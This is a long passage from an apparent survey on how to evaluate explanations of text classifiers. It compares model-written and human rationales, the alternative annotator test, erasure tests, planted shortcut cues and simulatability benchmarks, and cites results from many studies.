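Another way to judge model-written explanations is to see whether they are as useful as human ones. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried this on the task behind e-SNLI, where people often disagree about whether one sentence implies another. The ChaosNLI dataset records 100 people's labels for each pair of sentences. The researchers wanted a language model to estimate how those 100 labels split, using only a few labels and the reasons for them.

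For 341 pairs, they had four expert labels, each with a written explanation. They compared the estimates that Llama 3 and GPT-4o made with these explanations to the estimates the models made with explanations they had written themselves for the same labels. One of their measures is total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose label k and qₖ is the model's estimate. The result is the share of votes that would have to change labels to make the two distributions equal, so lower is better.

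| What the model received | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair alone | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Expert labels with human explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Expert labels with model-written explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| One model-written explanation for each possible label | 0.310 | 0.275 |

With the expert labels, it made almost no difference who wrote the explanations. Without those labels, the model-written explanations helped GPT-4o only a little and made Llama 3 worse by this measure. The content of the explanations also mattered, since the estimates got clearly worse when the researchers swapped in explanations that argued for the same labels but came from other sentence pairs.

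A further result weakens this support for using such explanations as references. One annotator judged whether each of 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations was accurate and relevant. The researchers then replaced the human explanations with either the approved or the rejected ones. The distance was 0.274 with the approved explanations and 0.271–0.273 with the rejected ones. This difference is tiny, but the rejected explanations did no worse, perhaps because they were more varied. Explanations can therefore help with this task even if a reader thinks they are wrong, but a reference explanation has to be right.

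Evidence on training classifiers is more mixed. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) attached explanations to 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 750 health claims from the HealthFC dataset. Four language models wrote explanations, and four BERT-like classifiers received them during both training and testing. The researchers conclude that the model-written explanations are highly competitive with human ones, but the two datasets gave opposite results.

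On e-SNLI, model-written explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points over no explanation, depending on the model and prompt, but accuracy was still 10 to 21 points lower than with human explanations. On HealthFC, accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher with model-written explanations than with human ones, with standard deviations of 3 to 6 points. HealthFC's explanations summarize medical evidence, while e-SNLI's explain why a label follows, as in "The person is standing, therefore they cannot be sitting".

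Some of the human advantage on e-SNLI may come from the human explanations revealing the label more often. The researchers told the language models not to hint at the label, while the e-SNLI annotators had seen the correct label and were writing to justify it.

The researchers also gave the explanations to three language models that they prompted but did not train. Model-written explanations lowered these models' accuracy on e-SNLI by 7 to 16 points compared with no explanation. On HealthFC, only Llama 3's explanations helped.

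### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons shows how good a model has to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no agreed threshold, so nobody can say whether an F1 of 0.6 is enough. They propose comparing the model with a human annotator. For example, a score of 0.66 would be good if a second annotator scored 0.60, but poor if that annotator scored 0.85.

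The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model annotate the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Ana. For each item, the researcher measures how closely Ana agrees with the remaining people and how closely the model agrees with them.
3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as Ana, ρ(model), and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model, ρ(Ana). Ties count towards both.
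4. A t-test then checks whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(Ana) − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

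For the t-test, each item gets a value d, which is 1 if Ana is closer to the others, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie. If d̄ is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of items, the test statistic is:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

Suppose Ana, two other people and a model highlight words in 100 posts. The model is closer to the other two people on 40 posts, Ana is closer on 35, and they tie on 25. Then ρ(model) is 0.65, ρ(Ana) is 0.60 and d̄ is −0.05. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.73 and p is about 0.04. If comparing the model with each of the other two people gives the same results, p must be below about 0.027 after the correction, so the model fails. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.88 and p is about 0.003, so the model passes.

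The same highlights can therefore pass if the annotators count as experts and fail if they count as crowd workers. The higher allowance for experts makes some sense, since they cost more, but it also lets a model pass even if it loses to the experts more often than it beats them. Researchers need to justify their ε and fix it before they see the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one form of prompt. None of the ten involves marking rationales. The closest is a set of short descriptions of abstract pictures, on which they tried four models and one passed. The test should still work for highlights, because step 2 can use any measure of similarity, including Jaccard.

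Annotating a sample would not cost much either. At the prices DeYoung and colleagues paid, three readings of 100 film reviews would cost about $210. Three readings of 100 clinical articles would cost about $3,900, compared with $31,000 for annotating the whole clinical dataset once.

Passing on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on the next. On images of skin lesions, the models passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. This is a reason to distrust any procedure that checks a model on hate speech and then uses it on grammar without another check. Mihaila and colleagues checked again on each new dataset, but they used 30 sentences and had no second person for comparison.

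The result also depends on the annotators. A model can easily pass against careless ones, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. When good annotators disagree a lot, as they do on hate speech, even a good model will often fail. The test also favours conventional answers. For labels, a model that always gave the majority's choice would get a perfect score. If a text has several correct explanations, as Wiegreffe and Marasović argue, a model will be penalised for giving a correct but unusual one. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest versions of the test that give more weight to minority opinions.

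### Checking a rationale after reading it

The alternative annotator test relies on people who annotate without seeing the model's answer. It is quicker to show people the model's rationale and ask whether it is right, and Mihaila and colleagues may have done this for their final test. Like *Learning to Explain*, their paper contradicts itself. The main text describes the annotators as independent, but the appendix describes them as verifying Claude's rationales.

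If the appendix is correct, the annotators were independent of each other but not of Claude. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. This is less reassuring if both started from the same highlights, because two people who approved every highlight would agree perfectly. HateXplain avoids this problem because its human highlights date from 2020. LIME-LLM had the best AUROC there too, so its lead over the other methods doesn't depend only on the doubtful references.

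An experiment on commonsense questions suggests that reading a rationale first changes people's judgement. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions and chose one right and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared the 3,000 ratings with those from an earlier study in which people saw no argument.

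| Argument shown | Social questions, right answer | Social questions, wrong answer | General questions, right answer | General questions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

An argument in favour made wrong answers look better, as we might expect. It also made right answers look worse, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers therefore shrank by more than 40% on both kinds of question. Checkers need that gap to tell good answers from bad ones, and showing them both arguments didn't restore it.

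The parallel with checking rationales is imperfect because people in this experiment rated answers, not rationales. The ratings without arguments also came from a separate round of data collection. For the social questions, the overall shift caused by supporting arguments was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), although rises and falls partly cancel out in that test. Highlighted words may sway people less than a written argument does, but they may also distract a checker from the words that the model missed.

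Replacing the human checker with another language model doesn't seem to solve the problem. When OpenAI's models did the rating, an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by 0.88 points on the social questions and 1.03 on the general ones, about twice as much as for people.

A safer check is to have people mark words before they see the model's highlights. If that is too expensive, researchers can mix in some deliberately bad highlights and count how many the checkers approve. Both methods take longer than a quick approval, so researchers lose some of the savings from using a language model.

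## The case that such references measure only plausibility

Even if a language model passes all of these checks and writes rationales as good as a careful annotator's, those rationales only give reasons for a label, whereas the explanation under test is an account of why one particular classifier chose that label. Critics argue that better rationales can't fix this mismatch, because the language model has almost no information about the classifier.

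### The argument step by step

1. The language model writes the reference from two things, a text and a label.
2. It sees neither the classifier's weights nor the labels that the classifier gives to other texts.
3. Two classifiers can give the same text the same label for different reasons.
4. Since the language model sees only the text and the label, both classifiers get the same reference.
5. Any given explanation therefore gets the same score for both classifiers, although it is true of at most one of them.
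6. So a good score can't show which reasons a classifier used.

The reference R(x, y) depends only on the text x and its label y, and an explanation e gets the score S(e, R(x, y)). The true explanation also depends on the classifier f, which does not appear in this formula. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to a common test for image classifiers, which checks whether an explanation picks out the right region of the picture. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a principle they call model relativism, which says that a measure of quality should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. Using one fixed reference for each input violates this principle.

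Giving the language model the predicted label instead of the correct one doesn't help, because the two classifiers have that label in common.

The argument requires only that two classifiers can agree about one review for different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some research on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, which they call the Model Assumption. This is believable only for models that agree on every input, so it doesn't rule out different reasoning in two classifiers that agree about one review but may disagree about the next.

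If the argument is right, these scores measure plausibility, or how closely an explanation resembles reasons that people would give. This is worth measuring if researchers call it plausibility. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of neural networks that process graphs, objects to calling similarity to human rationales "accuracy". Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, offer a rubric for grading written explanations by qualities such as coherence, conciseness and plausibility. They left out fidelity because it concerns the internal workings of AI models, so a good grade doesn't show that an explanation reflects those workings.

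*Learning to Explain* goes further and calls plausibility scores "a more principled evaluation framework" for high-stakes uses, partly because faithfulness tests have their own flaws. Those tests do have flaws, but a plausibility score still doesn't measure faithfulness.

### A classifier that relies on price

GPT-4.1's reference for the GPS review consisted of the words "best", "great", "gift", "husband" and "gps". Suppose most buyers who mentioned price in a classifier's training data were satisfied and were explaining why they had paid so much. The classifier learned to associate mentions of price with positive reviews, and it labels the GPS review positive because of the word "expensive".

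The true explanation, "expensive", is not one of the five reference words. All three words in the list "best, great, gift" are reference words, although the classifier used none of them. A second classifier might call the review positive because of "best" and "great". The table shows the F1 each explanation would get.

| Explanation | Classifier that uses "best" and "great" | Classifier that uses "expensive" |
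|---|---|---|
| The true explanation | 0.57 | 0 |
| "best, great, gift", whatever the classifier | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A perfectly faithful method averages 0.29 here, while a method that doesn't use the classifier at all averages 0.75. A researcher going by these scores would pick the second method, which is useless for explaining the classifier.

The price classifier will probably also call a review positive if it says "expensive and useless". Its developer needs to see the word "expensive" in the explanation, but including that word lowers the explanation's score against the reference. Akhavan Rahnama calls the general difficulty the "blame problem" in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (2023). When an explanation scores badly, either the explanation is wrong or the classifier has learned something strange, and we can't tell which from the score.

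*Tree-of-Evidence* (2026), by contrast, describes a method that searches hospital records for the evidence behind a model's prediction. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, the search will reveal it. The paper presents this as a strength, even though the resulting explanation may look strange.

### Testing only correct predictions

DFKI passes on a recommendation to keep only the texts that the classifier got right and was confident about, so that the classifier's mistakes don't affect the explanation's score.

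The filter would not detect the problem with the price classifier. The classifier labels the GPS review correctly, so the review stays in the test and the true explanation still scores zero. The filter would remove "expensive and useless", where someone might have noticed the problem from the wrong label. Requiring confident predictions wouldn't help either, because a classifier can be confident for a bad reason.

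An experiment with a different kind of task suggests that right answers often come from the wrong evidence. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions with four options each. It got 65.7% right. They then blanked out the questions, leaving only the passage and the options. BERT kept its original answer for 68.4% of the items it had got right and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. The gap may partly reflect greater confidence in the right answers, which makes them harder to shift. Still, BERT didn't need the question for about two-thirds of its correct answers, though an annotator would almost certainly have marked it as essential.

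Wrong predictions can also be more informative than correct ones. In *Tree-of-Evidence*, the search used up its budget on 7.3% of false alarms but only 0.3% of correct alarms in one set of records. In another set, the figures were 30.2% and 7.2%. A long search is therefore a sign that an alarm may be false, but a test limited to correct predictions would never reveal this. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the premise of testing only correct predictions. They hold that we should be able to explain incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones, and that tests which use the correct labels favour plausible explanations.

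### Sarkar's argument and how far it reaches

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) criticizes language models' explanations more directly. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation the same way it wrote the output, by predicting one word after another. It doesn't consult a record of the computation that produced the output. If information about that computation is unavailable when the model writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe, and contrasts them with the results of LIME and SHAP, which do depend on how the model behaves.

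The argument can't rest on E being "only another generated text", since a correct answer to a sum is also generated text. It depends on the lack of access, and Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong for models that explain themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to describe what activates directions in a network's internal representations. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 76 out of 100 when describing directions in its own representations, compared with 40 for a method that used the same model without this training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that such privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

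A language-model reference can't benefit from privileged access, because the model is explaining a different network. When GPT-4.1 explains a small classifier's label, it has different weights and training data from the classifier, and it did not produce the label. Sarkar's argument was about self-explanation, but it is stronger here. It also makes the usual test look backwards, because researchers score the output of LIME or SHAP, which at least depends on the classifier, against a text that does not.

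However, the argument doesn't apply to every account one model gives of another. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model from a different developer, to describe the Llama model's representations. It scored 70, not far behind Llama itself, because the researchers gave it the internal numbers it was describing.

A model can also learn about another by experimenting on it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 investigate odd behaviour in other models by editing their prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When Claude renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. Claude had thus found that the names caused the error in a separate model. So the problem with language-model references comes from what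 the prompt leaves out, which researchers could change.

### The reply from accuracy

Defenders of these references can accept all of this and still argue that a match is evidence. A classifier that is right nearly every time probably uses the cues that make its labels correct. A good language model lists those cues, so its list is a reasonable guess at what the classifier used. DFKI calls this the "central assumption" of all such comparisons, including those with human references.

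Ju and colleagues reject human rationales as ground truth, but they concede that when a method uses gradients or deletes words, any resemblance between its results and a human rationale may well come from the classifier. Such methods are given no human rationales to imitate.

A little probability shows what the reply needs. Treat a match as all or nothing, and let q be the probability that the classifier used the words in the reference. A faithful method then matches with probability q. Let u be the probability that an unfaithful method would name those words anyway. By Bayes' rule:

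odds of faithfulness after a match = odds before × q/u

A match with the reference is evidence that an explanation method is faithful only if a faithful method is more likely to match (probability q) than an unfaithful one (probability u). If q is 0.9 and u is 0.2, a match multiplies the odds that the method is faithful by 4.5. If both are 0.9, a match leaves the odds unchanged. If q is 0.5 and u is 0.9, a match should make us trust the method less.

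High accuracy can raise q, but by less than we might expect. Suppose 5% of reviews mention price and four-fifths of those are positive. A classifier that calls every review that mentions price positive, and has learned the proper cues for the rest, loses only one percentage point of accuracy. It could still be right 97% of the time, like Joshi and colleagues' classifiers on Amazon reviews, while q is close to zero for every review that mentions price. This can happen because accuracy is an average over the dataset, whereas the reply requires the classifier to use the right cues on the particular text.

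The accuracy figure can also mislead if the test texts contain the same accidental pattern as the training texts, such as the message headers that helped one classifier tell Christian documents from atheist ones.

Two further problems can lower q even when the classifier has learned nothing false. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes them for neural networks that classify graphs, and both also apply to text. First, a network may assign one label by default and use only evidence for the other. A sentiment classifier of this kind would call every review positive unless it detected a serious complaint, so it would classify the GPS review correctly without using "best" or "great". Second, a text may contain more evidence than the classifier needs. If "best" alone is enough, the complete true explanation is one word and covers only a fifth of the reference.

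As for u, the same paper warns that a trivial method can score well without any connection to the network's reasoning. In sentiment analysis, a list of common praise words would score well. Methods trained on rationales are also a concern. ExpNet, for example, learned to mark the words annotators would mark, so Ju and colleagues' concession doesn't apply to it.

The reply does have some experimental support. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each one would say about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

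gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The models' own explanations gave prediction gains of 30–36%, averaged by model family. Explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer were almost as useful, with gains of 28–33%. We would expect this if models often use the same cues when they agree.

But I don't expect the result to carry over fully to the usual case. The questions in this experiment described people by a short list of features, and all the models were general-purpose language models. A small classifier trained on one collection of reviews has more opportunity to learn coincidental patterns in those reviews.

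### Human references and machine-written ones

Ju and colleagues and Akhavan Rahnama directed their objections at human references, so these problems are not specific to language models. An annotator who highlights "best" and "great" also works from the text and the label, with no more information about the classifier than GPT-4.1 has.

People may not know their own reasons. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices after researchers had secretly altered the outcomes. Wang is writing about language models that explain human decisions, but the warning applies here too. A writer who already knows the outcome can give a plausible reason for it that doesn't reflect its cause.

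Human highlights are direct evidence of what people find plausible, but a language model's highlights are only a prediction of what people would choose. A match with them is therefore evidence of plausibility only to the extent that the model's highlights agree with people's on that task. If nobody has checked that agreement, the reference may not measure even plausibility.

Errors are also harder to notice in references written by one model. When three annotators mark different words, the researcher can see from their disagreement that the text has no single right answer, but one model gives only one list. If the model habitually includes words like "husband", it repeats the same mistake across thousands of references, and averaging doesn't remove it.

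A language model, however, can test the classifier before explaining it, which would be impractical for annotators. Karvonen and colleagues' system runs 5 to 15 experiments per investigation, at a cost of about $1–2. Even then, the researchers don't treat the written explanations as the truth, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. They score predictions only against the measured results of the experiments.

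## The case for testing explanations on the classifier itself

Many researchers think that every test of an explanation should use the classifier's own behaviour as the standard. Karvonen and colleagues take this approach, trusting only the measured results of their experiments. Researchers can also build a classifier whose reasons they know in advance. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, recommends looking beyond annotated references, partly because they cover few tasks.

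### Erasure tests

An erasure test removes the words that an explanation names and runs the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, its confidence should fall. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label for the text x, let r be the words the explanation selects, and let x \ r be the text without them. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)
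- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

An explanation is better when its comprehensiveness is high, meaning the rest of the text could not support the label as well, and its sufficiency is low, meaning the selected words were nearly enough on their own.

Take the imagined classifier that labels the GPS review positive because of "expensive", which occurs twice. The probabilities here are invented.

| What the classifier reads | Probability of "positive" |
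|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.90 |
| The review without "expensive" | 0.45 |
| Only "expensive", twice | 0.85 |
| The review without "best", "great" and "gift" | 0.88 |
| Only "best", "great" and "gift" | 0.50 |

The true explanation, "expensive", has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.05. The false explanation, "best, great, gift", is worse on both, at 0.02 and 0.40. Against GPT-4.1's list, the true explanation has an F1 of 0 and the false one 0.75, so the erasure test reverses that ranking.

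Both scores depend on how many words the researcher removes. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, so human references influence even this test. To avoid relying on one cutoff, they also remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranked words and average the drops in confidence. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

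AOPC = (1/(B + 1)) Σ [m(x) − m(x \ rₖ)], for k = 0 to B

Here B is 5, the number of steps, and rₖ contains the words removed by step k. At k = 0 nothing is missing, so the first drop is zero. For the 22-word GPS review, the five steps remove about 1, 1, 2, 4 and 11 words. Suppose a method ranks both occurrences of "expensive" first, and the probability falls to 0.80, 0.80, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40. The drops are 0.10, 0.10, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50, which add up to 1.62. Dividing by 6 gives an AOPC of 0.27.

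Whether a score of 0.27 is good depends on what a random ranking would get with the same classifier. On e-SNLI, random rankings averaged 0.081 and LIME averaged 0.437.

Researchers still use these tests, sometimes in modified form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the drop in probability. Its sufficiency score is the share of cases in which the selected words alone preserve the label, so a high score is good in this version. *Noiser* (2025) uses a "soft" version that randomly blanks out parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance score, which tests the whole ranking rather than only a selection of words.

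The versions of the test can disagree. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, the explanations that need the fewest deletions to change the label may have the worst sufficiency. Redundant evidence can also make the results misleading. If "best" and "great" are each enough for a positive label, deleting only one leaves the label unchanged, so the classifier wrongly appears to have ignored that word.

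### Text unlike the training data

The main objection to erasure tests is that they give the classifier texts unlike those it was trained on. Mihaila and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME's fragments, such as "expensive expensive". The classifier's confidence may fall because removing words broke the sentence, even if those words carried no evidence.

The size of the problem depends on how much text is deleted. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that deleting one word lowered BERT classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points on three datasets, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss must come from missing evidence, but the objection is more serious for sufficiency, which usually requires deleting nearly all the text.

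*ICE* (2026) addresses the objection by comparing each deletion with the deletion of random tokens, and applies this test to the reasoning steps that language models write before they answer. Its results on comprehensiveness differed from ERASER's in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those only ERASER's result was positive. In these cases, deleting random tokens had typically done about as much damage. The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs for a positive result, but they show why an erasure score needs a random baseline.

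Another reply is to delete the top-ranked words from the training texts too and train a new classifier on what remains, a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). On SST-2, Pham and colleagues scored each word by deleting it and measuring the change in the output. Removing the top 10% of words lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6%, while removing a random 10% lowered it only to 89.2%. The new classifier was trained on incomplete sentences, so it shouldn't make errors just because they are unfamiliar. But it is a different classifier, and it may learn to use words that the original ignored.

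Researchers can also replace words instead of deleting them. In a method called input marginalization, BERT proposes words w for the gap, each with a probability p(w). The score of the original word is:

score = L(f(x)) − L(Σ p(w) f(x with w in the gap))

Here f is the classifier's probability for the label, and L converts a probability p to log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)). Every altered text is now fairly natural, but predictable words get the wrong score. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The word is in effect replaced with itself, so its score is near zero even if the classifier depends on it. Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. For such words, the score depends on BERT's predictions and hardly at all on the classifier, which is the fault critics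 find in language-model references. LIME-LLM uses a newer language model to write the replacements, and it may avoid this problem because half of the replacements are meant to change the label.

*Double Trouble* also found that each method did best on the erasure test that altered text the same way the method did, which matters for all erasure tests. When the test deleted words, the method that deletes words did best (0.424 against 0.473 for input marginalization on SST-2, where lower is better). When the test had BERT replace words, input marginalization did best (0.492 against 0.507). LIME also deletes words, so its high scores in ERASER may partly reflect a match between method and test.

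The most thorough reply is to train the model on the kinds of changes the test will make. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a specified family of changes and the developers trained the model on changes of that kind. This removes the objection for new models, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier that was trained only on whole sentences.

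### Planted cues

Instead of interpreting a classifier's behaviour, researchers can decide its reasons in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) for film reviews and for comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They copied texts from each dataset, inserted an artificial word such as "#0" or "#1" into each copy, and set its label according to that word alone. They then added the copies to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger.

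Training a classifier on a cue doesn't guarantee that it uses the cue, so two checks were made. The trained classifier had to label new texts containing the cue almost perfectly, and its accuracy was never below 99.7%. A second classifier, trained only on the original data, had to do no better than chance on the same texts, and its accuracy was 50%. If both checks succeed, only the cue can explain the first classifier's accuracy.

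The cue was a single word, a word that counts only when a second word is present, or a pair of words whose order sets the label. An explanation's score is the share of its top one or two words that belong to the cue. The table shows the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair |
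|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

No method was best for both networks, and methods that did well with a single word didn't always do well with a pair. Small settings could also change scores a lot, as when integrated gradients' single-word score on BERT rose from 0.29 to 0.71 after the "blank" input was changed from zeros to mask markers. These results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences mean little.

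As with the price classifier, a language-model reference would probably give no credit to an explanation that correctly named "#1".

Researchers can also plant words without retraining the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ by a deliberate edit, such as an inserted sentiment word. It treats the network's internal features that respond to the edit as the correct answers. It first checks that its measure of the network's output moves in the right direction, since a measure that doesn't respond correctly to an inserted sentiment word can't support any claim about faithfulness.

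### Tasks with a known reason

The definition of some tasks seems to determine the reason for a classification. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It is a benchmark built from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages don't answer. The classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a given question. If it correctly predicts that it does, the reference is the sentence that contains the answer, so nobody has to annotate a reason.

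Rychener and colleagues tested two classifiers. Ranking sentences by their gradients put the right sentence first for 75% of passages with one classifier and 91% with the other. Integrated gradients did so for 67% and 86%, LIME for 58% and 70%, and random choice for about 25%. The comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage because it had only 100 altered copies of each passage to learn from. They estimated that using the default of 5,000 would have taken close to 200 days.

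Their own check also casts doubt on the reference. Removing the answer sentence nearly always left the first classifier's output the same or changed it completely. The probability of "yes" fell by 0.62 on average, so the classifier still found an answer in about 38% of passages after the answer was gone. It was right about the original versions of those passages, but it must have been able to use something else in them, so knowing what the task requires isn't enough to establish what a classifier uses.

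*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik, Alves and Kordik, 2025) shows the same gap more sharply. The researchers trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers with known rules. One classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies eight numbers by fixed weights and checks whether the total is above zero. Another was a decision tree with seven levels of yes-or-no questions, and a third, also a decision tree, approved or rejected mortgage applications. The language models learned to give an answer and, on a separate command, an explanation that worked through the rule and ended with a label. They generated each without the other in their input.

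On the seven-level tree, the explanations reached the correct label 98–99% of the time, but the answers were right only 45–52% of the time, which is about chance. The models could write out the rule step by step but couldn't apply it in one step. Scoring the explanations against the tree would have given them nearly full marks, although they had almost no connection with the answers.

Cahlik and colleagues then had the models write a short list of intermediate decisions before giving either the answer or the explanation. The answers and explanations now agreed in at least 99.5% of cases, including those where both were wrong. When the researchers flipped decisions in the list, almost all of the changes carried through to both. The explanations described the tree less accurately, reaching the correct label only 72–88% of the time, but they were more faithful because they described the models'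 answers much better.

### A newer benchmark with planted rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that planted rules in 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. Each copy reads ten named facts, for instance about a car, and answers yes or no according to a decision tree that uses one to four of them. The researchers kept only copies that followed their assigned tree more than 95% of the time. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, others learned to give a false rule based on other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

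The test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the classifier's decisions. GPT-5.1 receives ten of those decisions, sometimes with extra information, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | Model trained without explanations | Model trained on true explanations | Model trained on false explanations |
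|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

The model's own explanation was the most useful information when it was true, but worse than having no explanation when it was false. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, but only by 4 to 6 points. It helped much more with identifying the facts that mattered, raising the F1 for those facts from 62% to 78% for models without explanations. Much of the remaining difficulty was in recovering the exact thresholds, such as a risk score above 70. Several other ways of reading the network's internals barely helped.

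### From built cases to ordinary classifiers

A planted cue is unambiguous and sits in one place, but an ordinary classifier may combine weak evidence from a whole text. A method's failure to find a planted cue is therefore more informative than its success. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to work in a real audit, and that success on their benchmark doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Both points seem right, although the first assumes that the network stores a planted rule at least as accessibly as the other patterns it has learned.

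Real classifiers learn some cues like the ones researchers plant. Bastings and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT learned to ignore most of a film review if it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which also plants cues in film reviews, gives an example from a review with no planted cue. The review ends with "Rating: 4/10", and one attribution method gave "10" the highest score.

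The rankings of methods are less likely to carry over. They changed between BERT and the LSTM with the same data and the same cue, and they also change with the type of test. In ERASER's erasure test on e-SNLI, LIME beat gradients by 0.437 to 0.180. In *QUACKIE*, gradients beat LIME, and with planted cues in BERT, the size of the gradient did at least as well as LIME. Part of the difference may arise because LIME works by deleting words, as the erasure test does, but the studies also used different settings for both methods. A developer would therefore do better to plant a cue in their own data and retrain their own type of network than to rely on a published ranking. The cue should resemble the fault they are worried about.

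### Predicting what a model will do

Erasure tests and planted cues suit explanations that point to words in the text. A written explanation may mention facts that are not in the text, and an erasure test can't delete those. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a similar problem with images. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" cover much the same area of an image, so masking that area can't show which description is right.

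Simulatability avoids this problem because any explanation can be judged by how much it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. *Pando* measures a version of simulatability. *ALMANACS* (2023), by Mills, Su and colleagues, was an early automated test that used GPT-4 as the observer. It asked two small language models yes-or-no questions about made-up situations on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions.

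For each new question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar earlier questions, each with the model's probability of answering yes and an explanation of that answer. GPT-4 then estimated the probability for the new question. It got no explanation for that question, so no explanation could directly reveal the answer. The new questions also contained phrases absent from the earlier ones.

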